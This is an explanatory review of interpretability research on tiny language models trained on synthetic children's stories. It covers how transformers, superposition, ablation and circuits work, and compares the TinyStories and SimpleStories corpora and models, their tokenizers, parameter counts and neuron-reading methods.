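# Interpretability research on tiny language models trained on synthetic stories

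## What a story model is and what there is to interpret in it

A story model is a small language model trained only or mainly on simple stories written by a larger language model. Most have between 1 million and 70 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) introduced the corpus that started the practice, and *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) offers a more varied successor. Story models write passable English and cost little to train, and they have become a common subject for mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's weights and internal activity to work out how it produces its outputs.

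### From a prompt to a probability

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a piece of text, usually a common word but sometimes a fragment, so "Timmy" may be split into "Tim" and "my". During training, the model receives real text, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training tries to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. To write a story, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

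*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) runs a five-layer story model on the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", adapted from an example of Eldan and Li's. The model gives the token "eat" a probability of 0.98. It is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with the parts described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

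The model begins by looking up a vector for each token, in this case a list of 256 numbers. This is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running sum that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. By the last layer the residual stream at a given token is

final vector = token's own vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs.

If that sum held only the token's own vector, the model would have to predict the word after the prompt from "to" alone. At best, it could reproduce how often each word follows "to" in the training text, which would spread the probability across "eat", "play", "go" and many other words. The information that Jack is hungry sits several words back, so the model needs a way to move it to the final position.

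Attention heads do the moving. For the current token *i*, a head computes a query vector, and for *i* and each earlier token *j* a key vector and a value vector. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and converts the results into weights *A<sub>ij</sub>* that add up to one. It then averages the value vectors with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix *W<sub>O</sub>*, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream:

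head output at *i* = *W<sub>O</sub>* Σ<sub>j</sub> *A<sub>ij</sub>* *v<sub>j</sub>*.

The attention weights determine which tokens the head copies from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. A researcher can study the two separately. The model has eight heads in each layer, which run in parallel.

The feed-forward block, or MLP, follows the heads in each layer and works on one token at a time. It consists of MLP neurons, each with an input vector *k<sub>n</sub>* and an output vector *v<sub>n</sub>*. Neuron *n*'s activation is the dot product of *k<sub>n</sub>* with the residual stream, or zero if that product is negative (the ReLU function). The neuron then adds *v<sub>n</sub>*, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In most story models, many neurons are active on every token. Korznikov and colleagues built their model so that at most eight of the 8,192 neurons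 in a layer can act on any one token, which makes the example much easier to follow than in an ordinary model.

Finally, the model multiplies the last residual vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### TinyStories and the gap it filled

Before 2023, researchers who wanted a network small enough to analyze in detail could train one on an artificial task such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They worked out how some of these networks compute. But the networks do not process natural language, so, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, it is unclear how far the findings apply to models that do. Elhage and colleagues had analyzed small transformers in 2021, but only ones with at most two layers. They left out MLPs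 because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

The other choice was a small model trained on ordinary web text, but such models wrote badly. Eldan and Li note that models of around 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, rarely produce consistent text beyond a few words. A network that doesn't keep track of a character is of little use for studying how networks do so. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *The Tiny Model Revolution with Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li*, Li said language research lacked an equivalent of CIFAR-10, a set of small images on which vision researchers could train a decent model in a day. Li added that the existing synthetic text datasets were mostly arithmetic or string matching.

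They solved this by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write stories in words that a typical child of three or four would understand. The hard part was getting varied stories. Eldan recalled in the same interview that when GPT-4 was repeatedly asked for just a short story, it wrote about children scared of the slide at the park roughly a fifth of the time. So Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 basic words and put a random verb, noun and adjective into each request, along with random requirements such as a dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. One request included the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient" and required a bad ending. In the resulting story, a girl decorates her room in an ancient house until thunder brings the roof down.

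Models trained on these stories, each in at most 30 hours on a single graphics processor, wrote coherent paragraphs at sizes where web-trained models fail. Their abilities also improved visibly with size. In one prompt that the models had to continue, Lily likes cats and dogs, asks her mother for a dog, is told no, and "instead" asks for something. The model with 2.5 million parameters had Lily ask her mother for a dog again. The model with 8.3 million had her ask her father for a dog, and the model with 28 million had her ask him for a cat. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the family bring home a Chihuahua.

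A model that had only memorised its training stories would be a poor subject for this research. Eldan and Li found that most four- and five-word sequences in the generated text do not appear in the training set. They could not rule out subtler copying, in which the model reuses a plot and changes the details.

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, tested whether small models succeed on these stories because a child's vocabulary is easier to learn. They rebuilt the pipeline with a different story writer, Llama 3.1, and produced two corpora of a billion tokens each. For one, they kept the instructions about small children. For the other, they asked for stories aimed at college-educated readers, using words like "verisimilitude" and "itinerant". Models of 262,000 to 33 million parameters became about as coherent on the difficult stories as on the easy ones, while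 models of the same sizes struggled on web text. Models did better on corpora with fewer distinct word sequences. Stories produced from a template repeat themselves more, so there are fewer patterns to learn.

The experiment gives direct evidence against the vocabulary explanation, because varying reading difficulty changed little. The evidence for repetition is a correlation across a handful of corpora, but it matters for interpreting everything researchers have since found inside these models. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick also found that the models lose coherence when the prompt differs from the kind of text they were trained on. A story model is therefore competent only in a narrow, repetitive kind of English, and some of what it contains will reflect the template of its training stories.

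### Features and superposition

Researchers most want to find features inside a model. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this character is hungry" or "female name". Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features are the basic units of neural networks and that each corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) concede in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition of a feature is hard to give, and they work with several.

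Neurons would be easiest to interpret if each represented one feature. A neuron that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic, but many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights between them harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

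One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons or dimensions, as overlapping directions. Suppose a model has only two dimensions in which to store three features: "hungry", "loud noise" and "sorry". It can give them three directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Direction |
|---|---|
| hungry | (1, 0) |
| loud noise | (−0.5, 0.87) |
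| sorry | (−0.5, −0.87) |

If only "hungry" is present, the model stores (1, 0). To read a feature back, it computes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. The three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative ones into zero, so the model recovers all three values exactly from two numbers.

Now let "hungry" and "loud noise" occur together. The stored vector is the sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features are recovered at half strength. If all three features occur at once, the directions cancel and the stored vector is zero. The scheme therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each one independently appears on 1 percent of tokens, about 3 percent of tokens carry at least one feature, and only about one in a hundred of those carries two or more. Elhage and colleagues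 trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions when the features were often present, and stored more as the features became rarer.

Superposition and polysemanticity are easy to confuse, as the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, because when there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Two features in two dimensions can lie along the diagonals, so that both neurons respond to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons, such as in the residual stream. In Korznikov and colleagues' model, this stream has 256 numbers and connects layers of 8,192 neurons each.

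### Ablation and circuits

Knowing when a neuron fires isn't enough to tell what the model uses it for, so researchers usually test this by ablation. They remove a component, or set its activation to zero, and check how the output gets worse. The effect can be general or specific to one kind of text. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports that ablating neurons associated with narrative raises a model's prediction loss more on narrative text than on other text.

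A circuit is a small set of connected components that produce a particular behaviour. For the prompt about Jack, Korznikov and colleagues ranked neurons by how much ablating them changed the probability of "eat", then assembled a set of 11. Some of these neurons in the earliest layer fire on the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to names and to a character's hunger. Neurons in the last three layers promote verbs and, eventually, "eat".

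Two checks support the circuit. When every MLP neuron outside it is set to zero, the model still gives "eat" 95 percent of its original probability. When only the circuit's 11 neurons are set to zero, the probability falls to a fifth of its original value. Both checks are needed because they can disagree. For a prompt about a girl who brushes her hair and looks in the "mirror", three neurons alone reproduce 96 percent of the probability, yet removing them still leaves 90 percent, evidently because other neurons can do the same job.

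The circuit is also a partial account because it lists only MLP neurons. The attention heads keep running in both checks, so the circuit doesn't show how the information about hunger gets from the third word to the last. In this model, a ten-token prompt can activate at most 400 of the nearly 41,000 neurons, so a circuit of 11 is less remarkable than it sounds.

### Three senses of "interpretable"

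Calling a neuron or another part of a model interpretable can mean quite different things, and the evidence for the claim depends on the meaning.

The weakest claim about part of a model is that a person can describe it. To describe a neuron, a researcher collects the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. One neuron in the last layer of Korznikov and colleagues' model fires on "loud noise" and "loud bang", which makes it easy to describe. But people are good at finding patterns in a short list, and the strongest activations may not resemble the weaker ones. Such a description also covers only what activates the neuron, not its effect on the output. A neuron in the earliest layer of the same model fires on "good" and "great", while the words that its output vector most directly favours include "hiding", "mad" and "bump". Presumably its main effect comes through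 later layers.

A stronger claim is that the description predicts when the part fires. In the AutoInterp procedure that Korznikov and colleagues use, a language model writes a description from the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. It then receives 20 new passages, ten on which the neuron fires and ten on which it does not, and sorts them using only the description. Guessing scores 0.5. This test is harder to pass by accident, although this version samples stronger activations more often and so tests the description less on weak ones. Neurons in models trained on web text tend to do badly on tests of this type. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that, by a different and stricter measure, GPT-4 found short explanations that captured more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons.

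The strongest claim is that interventions confirm what the part does. When Korznikov and colleagues set the hunger neuron in the "eat" circuit to a strongly negative value, the probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" dropped sharply and those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" rose. A description can pass the prediction test but fail this one, for example if the neuron has little effect on the model's output or another part can do the same job. Olah and colleagues used an even stricter test for neurons that detect curves in images. They set the weights by hand, following their own explanation, and got detectors that behaved much like the originals.

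Eldan and Li wrote in 2023 that story models appeared substantially more interpretable than larger models. They meant that a person could describe what some of the neurons and attention heads respond to, and they called the evidence preliminary.

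## Choosing a story corpus and a model

Researchers who want to study a story model can start from three families of published models. Eldan and Li released the TinyStories models in 2023, under names that run from TinyStories-1M to TinyStories-33M. Nabeshima, in *tinymodel*, released TinyModel, a single model trained on a cleaned version of the same corpus and designed for interpretability. Finke, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing SimpleStories*, set out to replace the corpus itself, and their project trained five models on the new stories. The largest published model in each family looks like this:

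| | TinyStories-33M | TinyModel | SimpleStories-35M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 768 | 512 |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50,257 | 10,000 | 4,096 |
| Longest input, in tokens | 512 | 256 | 512 |
| Layer normalisation | yes | no | yes |
| Activation function | GELU | ReLU | SwiGLU |
| Total parameters | 68 million | 44 million | 35 million |

Earlier research has used TinyStories, so anyone who wants to compare new findings with old ones has a reason to stay with it. The announcement of SimpleStories, a newer corpus, on the forum LessWrong mentions 23 search results there for "TinyStories".

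### Depth, normalisation and activation functions

Extra layers multiply the routes by which one part of a model can influence another. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP, and information can pass through each block or bypass it along the residual stream. A model with *L* layers therefore has 2<sup>2*L*</sup> routes from a token's vector to the output, which is 4 routes for one layer, 256 for four layers and almost 17 million for twelve. Most carry very little information, but a researcher has to find out which ones matter.

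Shallow models are less capable, though the losses are small down to about four layers. Eldan and Li trained models of many shapes and had GPT-4 grade their stories out of ten. They also trained versions on TinyStories-Instruct, a variant of the corpus in which each story follows a list of requirements, such as words to include or a summary of the plot. At a width of 768, the results were:

| Layers | Loss | Consistency | Following instructions |
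|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 8.4 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| 12 | 1.18 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

Width and depth seem to matter for different abilities. On a set of hand-written prompts, the one-layer model got some everyday facts right but failed every prompt that required it to keep track of the context. A model with eight layers and a width of only 64 got no facts right but stayed consistent with the context several times. The prompt sets are small, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it is a reason to avoid one-layer models when studying how information travels between sentences.

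Layer normalisation is a bigger obstacle than it sounds. Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each block reads it, which helps to keep training stable. In a common version called RMSNorm, the block receives not *x* but

*x* / √(average of the squared entries of *x*),

multiplied by learned constants. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to one entry of the residual stream. If the entries have a typical size of 1, the next block reads roughly 2. If other components have doubled the typical size, it reads roughly 1. The neuron's effect thus depends on everything else in the stream.

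TinyModel has no such step. If a later neuron has the input vector *k*, the quantity that determines whether it fires is an exact sum:

*k* · *x* = *k* · (token and position vectors) + *k* · (outputs of earlier heads) + *k* · (outputs of earlier MLPs),

plus a constant. A researcher can read off how much each earlier component contributed. In a model with normalisation, the usual workaround is to hold the scale fixed at its value for one prompt, but an ablation can change the scale and spoil the calculation. In a comment on the SimpleStories project document, Rick Goldstein asked for models without layer normalisation and wasn't sure that training them would work. TinyModel is evidence that it can, at least with four layers.

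The activation function determines what it means for a neuron to be off. With TinyModel's ReLU, an inactive neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. The TinyStories models use GELU, a smooth version of ReLU that lets small negative values through, so a neuron that looks inactive can still contribute a little. The SimpleStories models follow the design of Llama, a family of larger language models, and use SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream. The product can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can add its output vector on one token and subtract it on another. A description of the neuron has to cover both cases.

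*TinyModel* also comes with trained dictionaries, which the other two families don't include as standard. Nabeshima supplies sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs and transcoders for the MLPs. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units of a large learned dictionary. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input in the same sparse way. One line of code returns the activation of any unit on any text. The drawback is that the dictionaries' size and sparsity are already fixed. Nabeshima also warns that the software is at an early stage and probably has bugs.

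### Counting parameters

The names of these models are a poor guide to their size. The table of token vectors, known as the embedding, has vocabulary × width entries. Each layer has about 12 × width² weights: four square matrices for attention, and two matrices four times as large for the MLP. TinyStories-33M and TinyModel both have four layers and a width of 768, which makes them easy to compare:

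| | TinyStories-33M | TinyModel |
|---|---|---|
| Layers (4 × 12 × 768²) | 28.3 million | 28.3 million |
| Embedding | 50,257 × 768 = 38.6 million | 10,000 × 768 = 7.7 million |
| Separate output matrix | none | 7.7 million |
| Sum | 66.9 million | 43.7 million |

Position vectors and other small parts bring the total to about 68 million parameters for "33M" and about 44 million for "44M". So "33M" is over 50 percent larger, although the two models have the same number of weights in their layers.

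*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* explains the discrepancy by noting that the parameter counts in the TinyStories model names leave out the embedding, but even that does not quite give 33 million. For a model of the same depth and width, vinothkumarn's *Llama TinyStories* lists 28.3 million parameters outside the embedding and 66.9 million in all. The weight file that roneneldan published as *TinyStories-33M* is 291 megabytes, enough for about 73 million numbers at four bytes each, though a small part of the file holds true-or-false masks instead of parameters.

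The gap is proportionally larger for the smallest model. TinyStories-1M has eight layers and a width of 64, so its layers hold about 0.4 million weights and its embedding 3.2 million. *IllaryiaStories-1M*, a further-trained version of it, is listed at about 3.75 million parameters. Most of these parameters are largely unused, because Eldan and Li kept only the 10,000 most common tokens of the original vocabulary. In TinyStories-33M, the embedding rows for the roughly 40,000 dropped tokens account for 31 million parameters, nearly half the model.

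Which parameters are counted affects any claim about how small a coherent language model can be. The figure in SimpleStories-1.25M includes all the parameters, while the figure in TinyStories-1M does not, so SimpleStories-1.25M is a third of the size of TinyStories-1M despite the larger number in its name. For interpretability, it is more useful to report both the total and the number of weights in the layers, because the layers combine information from different words.

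### How SimpleStories varies its stories

The SimpleStories team wanted a new corpus mainly because TinyStories is repetitive. They found that 59 percent of its stories contain the phrase "once upon a time" and 28 percent contain "there was a little". A model can lower its loss considerably by memorising such phrases, and a component that seems to recognise the start of a story may only be reproducing "once upon a time". The most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories, "took a deep breath", occurs in 7 percent of stories.

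TinyStories also has simpler faults: duplicated stories, stray characters from an encoding error, and some violent content. According to the SimpleStories project document, the violence comes from the instruction to write a bad ending in stories whose characters are often children. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using a cleaned copy of TinyStories. Nabeshima published one for TinyModel, and the user karpathy published another on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The karpathy copy, last updated in February 2026, has 2.73 million stories and leaves out those written by the weaker GPT-3.5.

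For the new corpus, the team had GPT-4o-mini write about 2 million stories in English and 2 million in Japanese. Each request combined a theme, a topic, a writing style and a narrative feature from fixed lists. One example was a request for 12 two-paragraph stories about responsibility, with secret societies, in a lyric style and with inner monologue. Half of the requests also specified a point of grammar, such as the progressive aspect, and one third specified a type of author, such as "someone curious" or "a cruel person". The four main lists alone allow about 1.8 million combinations. The team included some themes, such as betrayal, deception and long-term thinking, so that researchers can study how models represent concepts that matter for AI alignment.

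The requests also specified how a story should begin, for instance with a noun starting with "p", because different first words lead to different stories.

SimpleStories is more varied than TinyStories but still often formulaic. The team identified the hundred most common sequences of six parts of speech in each corpus, such as the one in "a small bird on the grass". Every TinyStories sample contained at least one of that corpus's hundred sequences, and 89 percent of SimpleStories samples contained at least one of theirs. GPT-4o-mini rated SimpleStories as much more diverse in content and style, and its ratings for simplicity did not differ significantly between the two. These ratings may be biased because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the SimpleStories corpus, but the sequence counts support its rating on diversity.

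The team recommends SimpleStories over TinyStories for analyzing small models, but also argues in its project document that formulaic stories presumably produce simpler models, which can be an advantage for interpretability. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick's results on repetition support this argument. TinyStories may therefore be the better choice for developing a method, and SimpleStories for checking that the method doesn't depend on a few stock phrases.

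### Labels and what the models learn about them

The request used to generate each SimpleStories story is on record, so every story has labels. A researcher who suspects that a direction in a model represents betrayal can use the labels to find thousands of stories to test it on. TinyStories has more of this information than its critics suggest. Its documentation, in a copy uploaded by blackcake, lists an archive with the prompt and other data for each story. But these prompts mostly list random words to include and a few features such as a plot twist.

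A label records what GPT-4o-mini was told to write, which may differ from what it wrote. To check this, the team gave GPT-4o-mini 200 stories and asked it to pick the original labels from the full lists:

| Label | Options | Accuracy from guessing | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 48 | 2% | 49% |
| Theme | 63 | 2% | 22.5% |
| Narrative feature | 26 | 4% | 15.5% |
| Style | 23 | 4% | 14.5% |

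All four are well above chance, and the team treats them as lower bounds on label quality. The lists support this, because they include separate topics that are hard to tell apart, such as "outer space" and "space exploration", or "lost cities" and "lost civilizations". The low scores for style and narrative features are still a warning. If a supposed "irony" unit doesn't fire on stories labeled "irony", the stories may not be ironic.

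The team then used linear probes to test whether their models pick up the labels. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. They took the residual stream after a given layer, combined each story's token vectors into one weighted sum, and trained a linear classifier on about 262,000 labelled stories. The probes beat GPT-4o-mini's guesses for every model except the smallest, but they had the advantage of training on labelled examples, while GPT-4o-mini had only the lists of options.

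The probes worked best at layer 6 of the ten-layer, 30-million-parameter model. Accuracy was roughly 30 percent lower near the first layers of the two largest models, and in the smallest model it was often only about half the best accuracy. The team concludes that the larger models learn to detect the labels internally instead of finding them in individual tokens.

Their control experiments support a weaker version of that conclusion. When they ablated attention in the 35-million-parameter model, new probes were still 50 to 80 percent as accurate as the original ones. When they randomized all the model's weights, probes were still about 40 percent as accurate. A random network preserves much of the information about which words a story contains, and a story that contains "pirate" is probably about pirates. Training clearly adds something, but much of a probe's success comes from the story's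 vocabulary. A good probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it predicts the next word.

### The tokenizer

SimpleStories models use a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, less than a tenth of the size of GPT-2's. Their developers built it from their own stories, starting with common prefixes and suffixes such as "un", "re", "ed" and "ing". To measure its effect, they trained the 12-layer architecture on SimpleStories with this vocabulary and with GPT-2's, then had a GPT-based judge score 200 stories from each model on a 100-point scale. The custom vocabulary raised the coherence score by 26.7 points and the overall quality score by 27.5, and it cut the total parameter count from 65 million to 35 million.

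Such a large effect makes it hard to compare the two corpora by their models' scores. The SimpleStories models score higher than TinyStories-33M, although the best one leads only narrowly on grammar. Some of that lead must come from the tokenizer, and some from the architecture, since a TinyStories model rebuilt in the Llama design also improved. The comparison still needs a TinyStories model with a tokenizer fitted to TinyStories, which the team acknowledges they did not train. They also did not try a standard tokenizer of the same size, so the tokenizer's benefit could come from its smaller vocabulary rather than its prefixes and suffixes.

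A small vocabulary can make a model easier to interpret in some ways and harder in others. A token like "ed" can give the past tense its own visible marker. But more words are split into pieces, such as "anx" and "iety", and the model has to use some of its weights to put them back together, as a comparison of weights learned from the two corpora also shows. TinyModel limits its vocabulary more crudely, by replacing every token outside the 10,000 most frequent with a single "unknown" token. According to a note in Nabeshima's code, between 1 and 6 percent of stories contain at least one unknown token.

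### Training costs and checkpoints

Story models take so little compute to train that a researcher can make a new one instead of accepting a published design. Eldan and Li used a V100, a graphics processor that was several years old in 2023. The SimpleStories team reports that each of its models trains within 12 hours on one A100, the V100's successor. The project later released a second version of all five models, with longer training and a vocabulary trimmed to 4,019 tokens. Logs that chandanms published as *Chandanms's workspace* show runs of 28 minutes for the smallest model and 89 minutes for the largest, on unnamed hardware. Each run covered 60,000 steps of 32,768 tokens, or almost 2 billion tokens.

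At these prices, a researcher can repeat a training run with different random starting weights and check whether a finding recurs. In the logs, the loss on held-out stories was 2.32 for the 1.25-million-parameter model and 1.55 for the 35-million one, which means they typically gave the correct next token a probability of 10 and 21 percent, respectively. These losses are not comparable with those of TinyStories models, because a token in one vocabulary may cover more text than a token in another.

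Checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, let researchers study when a component forms. The second SimpleStories version has them at regular intervals, as do the 35 models that Korznikov and colleagues released in October 2026. Timaeus' *dodecahedron 32m*, which was trained on web text instead of stories, has 53 checkpoints, nine of them from the first ten steps of training. Timaeus trained this 32-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens with eight H100s, far more powerful processors than a story model needs. Its checkpoints give a finer record of early training, but models of this size struggle to write coherent web text.

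### Behaviours that story models lack

Whatever its architecture, a model must be able to do the thing a researcher wants to explain. Factual recall is the clearest case where this matters. TinyStories was meant to teach grammar and simple reasoning with as little world knowledge as possible. In one of Eldan and Li's prompts, a boy asks his mother what language people speak in France. The model with 28 million parameters completed her answer with English, and the one-layer model with Spanish. The four-layer configuration used for TinyStories-33M got it right, and the larger models correctly completed a prompt about a ball thrown into the air by saying that it comes down. But these scattered facts are too few for studying how a model stores and retrieves thousands of them.

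SYNTH, a synthetic corpus generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, is better suited to that question. *It's All Training* (2026) describes the corpus and several models trained on it. The smallest, Monad, has 56 million parameters, about the size of a large story model. Because the source articles are known, a researcher can check which facts the model had a chance to learn.

The story models sometimes show simple reasoning, but it is easy to overestimate. In another prompt, Jack visits his grandmother on weekends and goes to school on weekdays, and the model has to say where he was going last weekend. Five of the story models with several layers answered school, while the four-layer model and the one-layer model answered his grandmother's house. Both places appear in the prompt, so a model could choose correctly by luck, and the one-layer model probably did, since it failed on other prompts.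 Before looking for a circuit, it is worth testing many versions of a prompt, including some where the other answer is correct.

Long-range behaviour is out of reach because the stories and the models' context windows are short. The average TinyStories sample has 175 words and the average SimpleStories sample 225, and TinyModel can't process more than 256 tokens at a time. Korznikov and colleagues set the same limit for their models. Joseph Bloom, another contributor to the SimpleStories project document, considered the older stories too short because much of the interesting behaviour of language models probably depends on longer contexts. Longer inputs help only if later parts of a story depend on details from much earlier.

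Story corpora are now available in more languages. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) extends the TinyStories approach to 17 Indic languages, using a mix of newly generated and translated stories. SimpleStories also has a Japanese half, but the team evaluated only the English half, so anyone who trains on the Japanese stories will first have to check their quality.

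## Reading neurons and attention heads one at a time

The simplest way to study a trained story model is to look at its parts one at a time and see what each responds to. Eldan and Li did this for neurons and attention heads in 2023, and the claim that story models are easier to interpret than large models comes from their results.

### Listing the tokens that excite a neuron

To read a neuron, a researcher runs the model on a collection of texts, records the neuron's activation on every token, sorts the tokens by activation and looks at the top few in their sentences. Eldan and Li used 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens in all. Their subject was the smallest TinyStories model, with eight layers and a width of 64, and they showed the results for four of its neurons:

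| Neuron | Eldan and Li's description | One of the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, number 1 | pronouns that are the subject | Dad said, "I turned off the water to fix a pipe." |
| Layer 7, number 2 | the action in the sentence | She kicked it and ran after it, laughing. |
| Layer 6, number 1 | adjectives | She did not like the mean king. |
| Layer 7, number 54 | the first appearance of the protagonist | Once upon a time, there was a modest girl named Sue. |

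The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so taking neuron 1 is as good as drawing one at random. The first three were therefore not picked for being easy to read. Neuron 54 was picked because it had the largest activation of any neuron on any token.

Other descriptions also fit the sentences. In all six sentences for the first neuron, a character says something that begins with "I" or "We". The neuron could therefore respond to first-person pronouns, or to the first word of a quotation, and not to "she" or "they". All five sentences for number 54 contain the word "named". It may only detect a name that follows "named", which is much simpler to compute than who the story is about.

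New sentences could help test which of these descriptions fits. If neuron 54 tracks protagonists, it should fire on "Anna" in a story that opens with "Anna and Ben were playing in the park", but not when a minor character "named Tim" appears halfway through. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a 2023 project that used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, supports this kind of check. Descriptions scored better after GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the neuron's activations on them.

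A list of top activations also leaves out weak ones, which can make two neurons look equally clear when they aren't. Korznikov and colleagues show passages that activate each neuron near its peak, at about half the peak and at about a tenth. One neuron in their Sparse Transformer peaks on "lesson" in phrases like "learned a hard lesson", and at a tenth of the peak it still fires in sentences like "She learned that playing with steel can be lots of fun". Another peaks on the colon or dash just before a surprise, as in "they saw something beautiful: a rainbow", but at a tenth of the peak it fires on words like "it" and "that", including in a sentence about how foolish it was to throw a telephone away.

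Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found the same trade-off when a language model writes the descriptions. The model tends to write a short, specific description that misses the rest of what the unit does if it is given only the strongest examples, but it sometimes writes one too broad to be useful if the examples come from the whole range.

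Twenty stories are also a small sample. The "lesson" neuron fires on 0.03 percent of tokens, so it would fire only two or three times in the stories' 8,000 tokens. Neurons in ordinary story models usually fire more often than that, but a neuron with several meanings could easily have one that is just as rare.

### The comparison with GPT-2 XL

Eldan and Li applied the same procedure to two neurons of the much larger GPT-2 XL and could not identify a role for either. One activated on tokens in sentences about fog, a grumpy nurse, and a girl who liked to keep her toys in the right place.

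Two neurons are a very small sample of GPT-2 XL's 307,200. Even if a third of them were easy to describe, two picked at random would both be hard to describe 44 percent of the time. The neurons also came from different depths in the two models. In the story model, Eldan and Li mostly used the next-to-last layer, because they reasoned that tokens have been through most of the processing by then. In GPT-2 XL, they used neurons from around layer 12 of 48. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched language models for neurons that track particular features, and found many features in superposition in early layers but seemingly dedicated neurons in middle layers, so a layer a quarter of the way up may not have been a fair choice.

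The text is a bigger problem, because GPT-2 XL was trained on web pages but Eldan and Li examined its neurons using children's stories. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes several neurons in GPT-2 models that are easy to interpret, including some that respond to a particular letter, one that fires when the previous token contains a comma, and one that fires in medical text. The medical neuron would have almost nothing to respond to in 20 stories for three-year-olds. Its top activations would come from whatever text excited it slightly, so it would look meaningless.

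*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) shows that the choice of text can also make a neuron's role look clear when it isn't. One neuron in BERT, an older language model, seemed to respond to the meanings of song titles on one set of sentences, but the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most had nothing to do with song titles. Many neurons responded to a consistent pattern within each dataset, but the pattern changed from one dataset to another. The paper recommends using several datasets. This is less of a problem for a story model, which was trained only on stories and can handle little else, so the 20 stories were a reasonable test for that model but a poor one for the other.

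Finally, the two models differ in size and training text. If story models are easier to read, the reason could be their small size or the limited content of the stories. To tell these apart, someone would have to read neurons in a large model trained on stories and in a small model trained on web text.

Eldan and Li called their evidence preliminary, but wrote in the same paper's conclusion that they had shown "much higher interpretability". They compared four neurons with two, which is too few to support that claim.

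### Plotting where a head attends

An attention map is a grid with a row for each token and a column for each token it can look back to. The shade of each cell shows the attention weight *A<sub>ij</sub>*, the share of token *i*'s attention that goes to token *j*. A head that always attends to the previous token produces a diagonal stripe, and one that attends to the same word from many positions produces a vertical stripe in that word's column.

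For this part, Eldan and Li used a model with a single layer, a width of 1,024 and 16 heads. A head in a deeper model may only prepare information for later heads, but this model has no later heads, so whatever a head moves can affect only the prediction at that token, directly or through the MLP. They plotted all 16 heads on one short story, in which Lucy can't find her banana and Tom helps her look for it in the park.

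The heads fell into two groups. Several attended by distance. In these, each token attended a set number of places back, and the number differed between heads. Others attended by meaning. In one, "the" and "a" attended to "banana". In another, they attended to "park", and in a third, most words attended to "Tom" and "Lucy". Eldan and Li suggest that heads with a fixed short range can help predict words like "and", which depend mostly on their neighbours. A word like "banana" depends on what the story is about, so they suggest the model also needs heads that attend to the story's main characters and objects.

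This is plausible, but the maps don't show that the heads do this job. "Park" occurs only once in the story, and a head can only look back, so only the five articles after it can attend to it. Those articles are followed by "banana", "while", "banana", "good" and "banana", so the "park" head never attends to "park" just before the model writes "park". The "banana" head does better, since "banana" follows three of its six articles. One of the other three is "the" in "the park", where, as Eldan and Li remark, the model still wrote "park".

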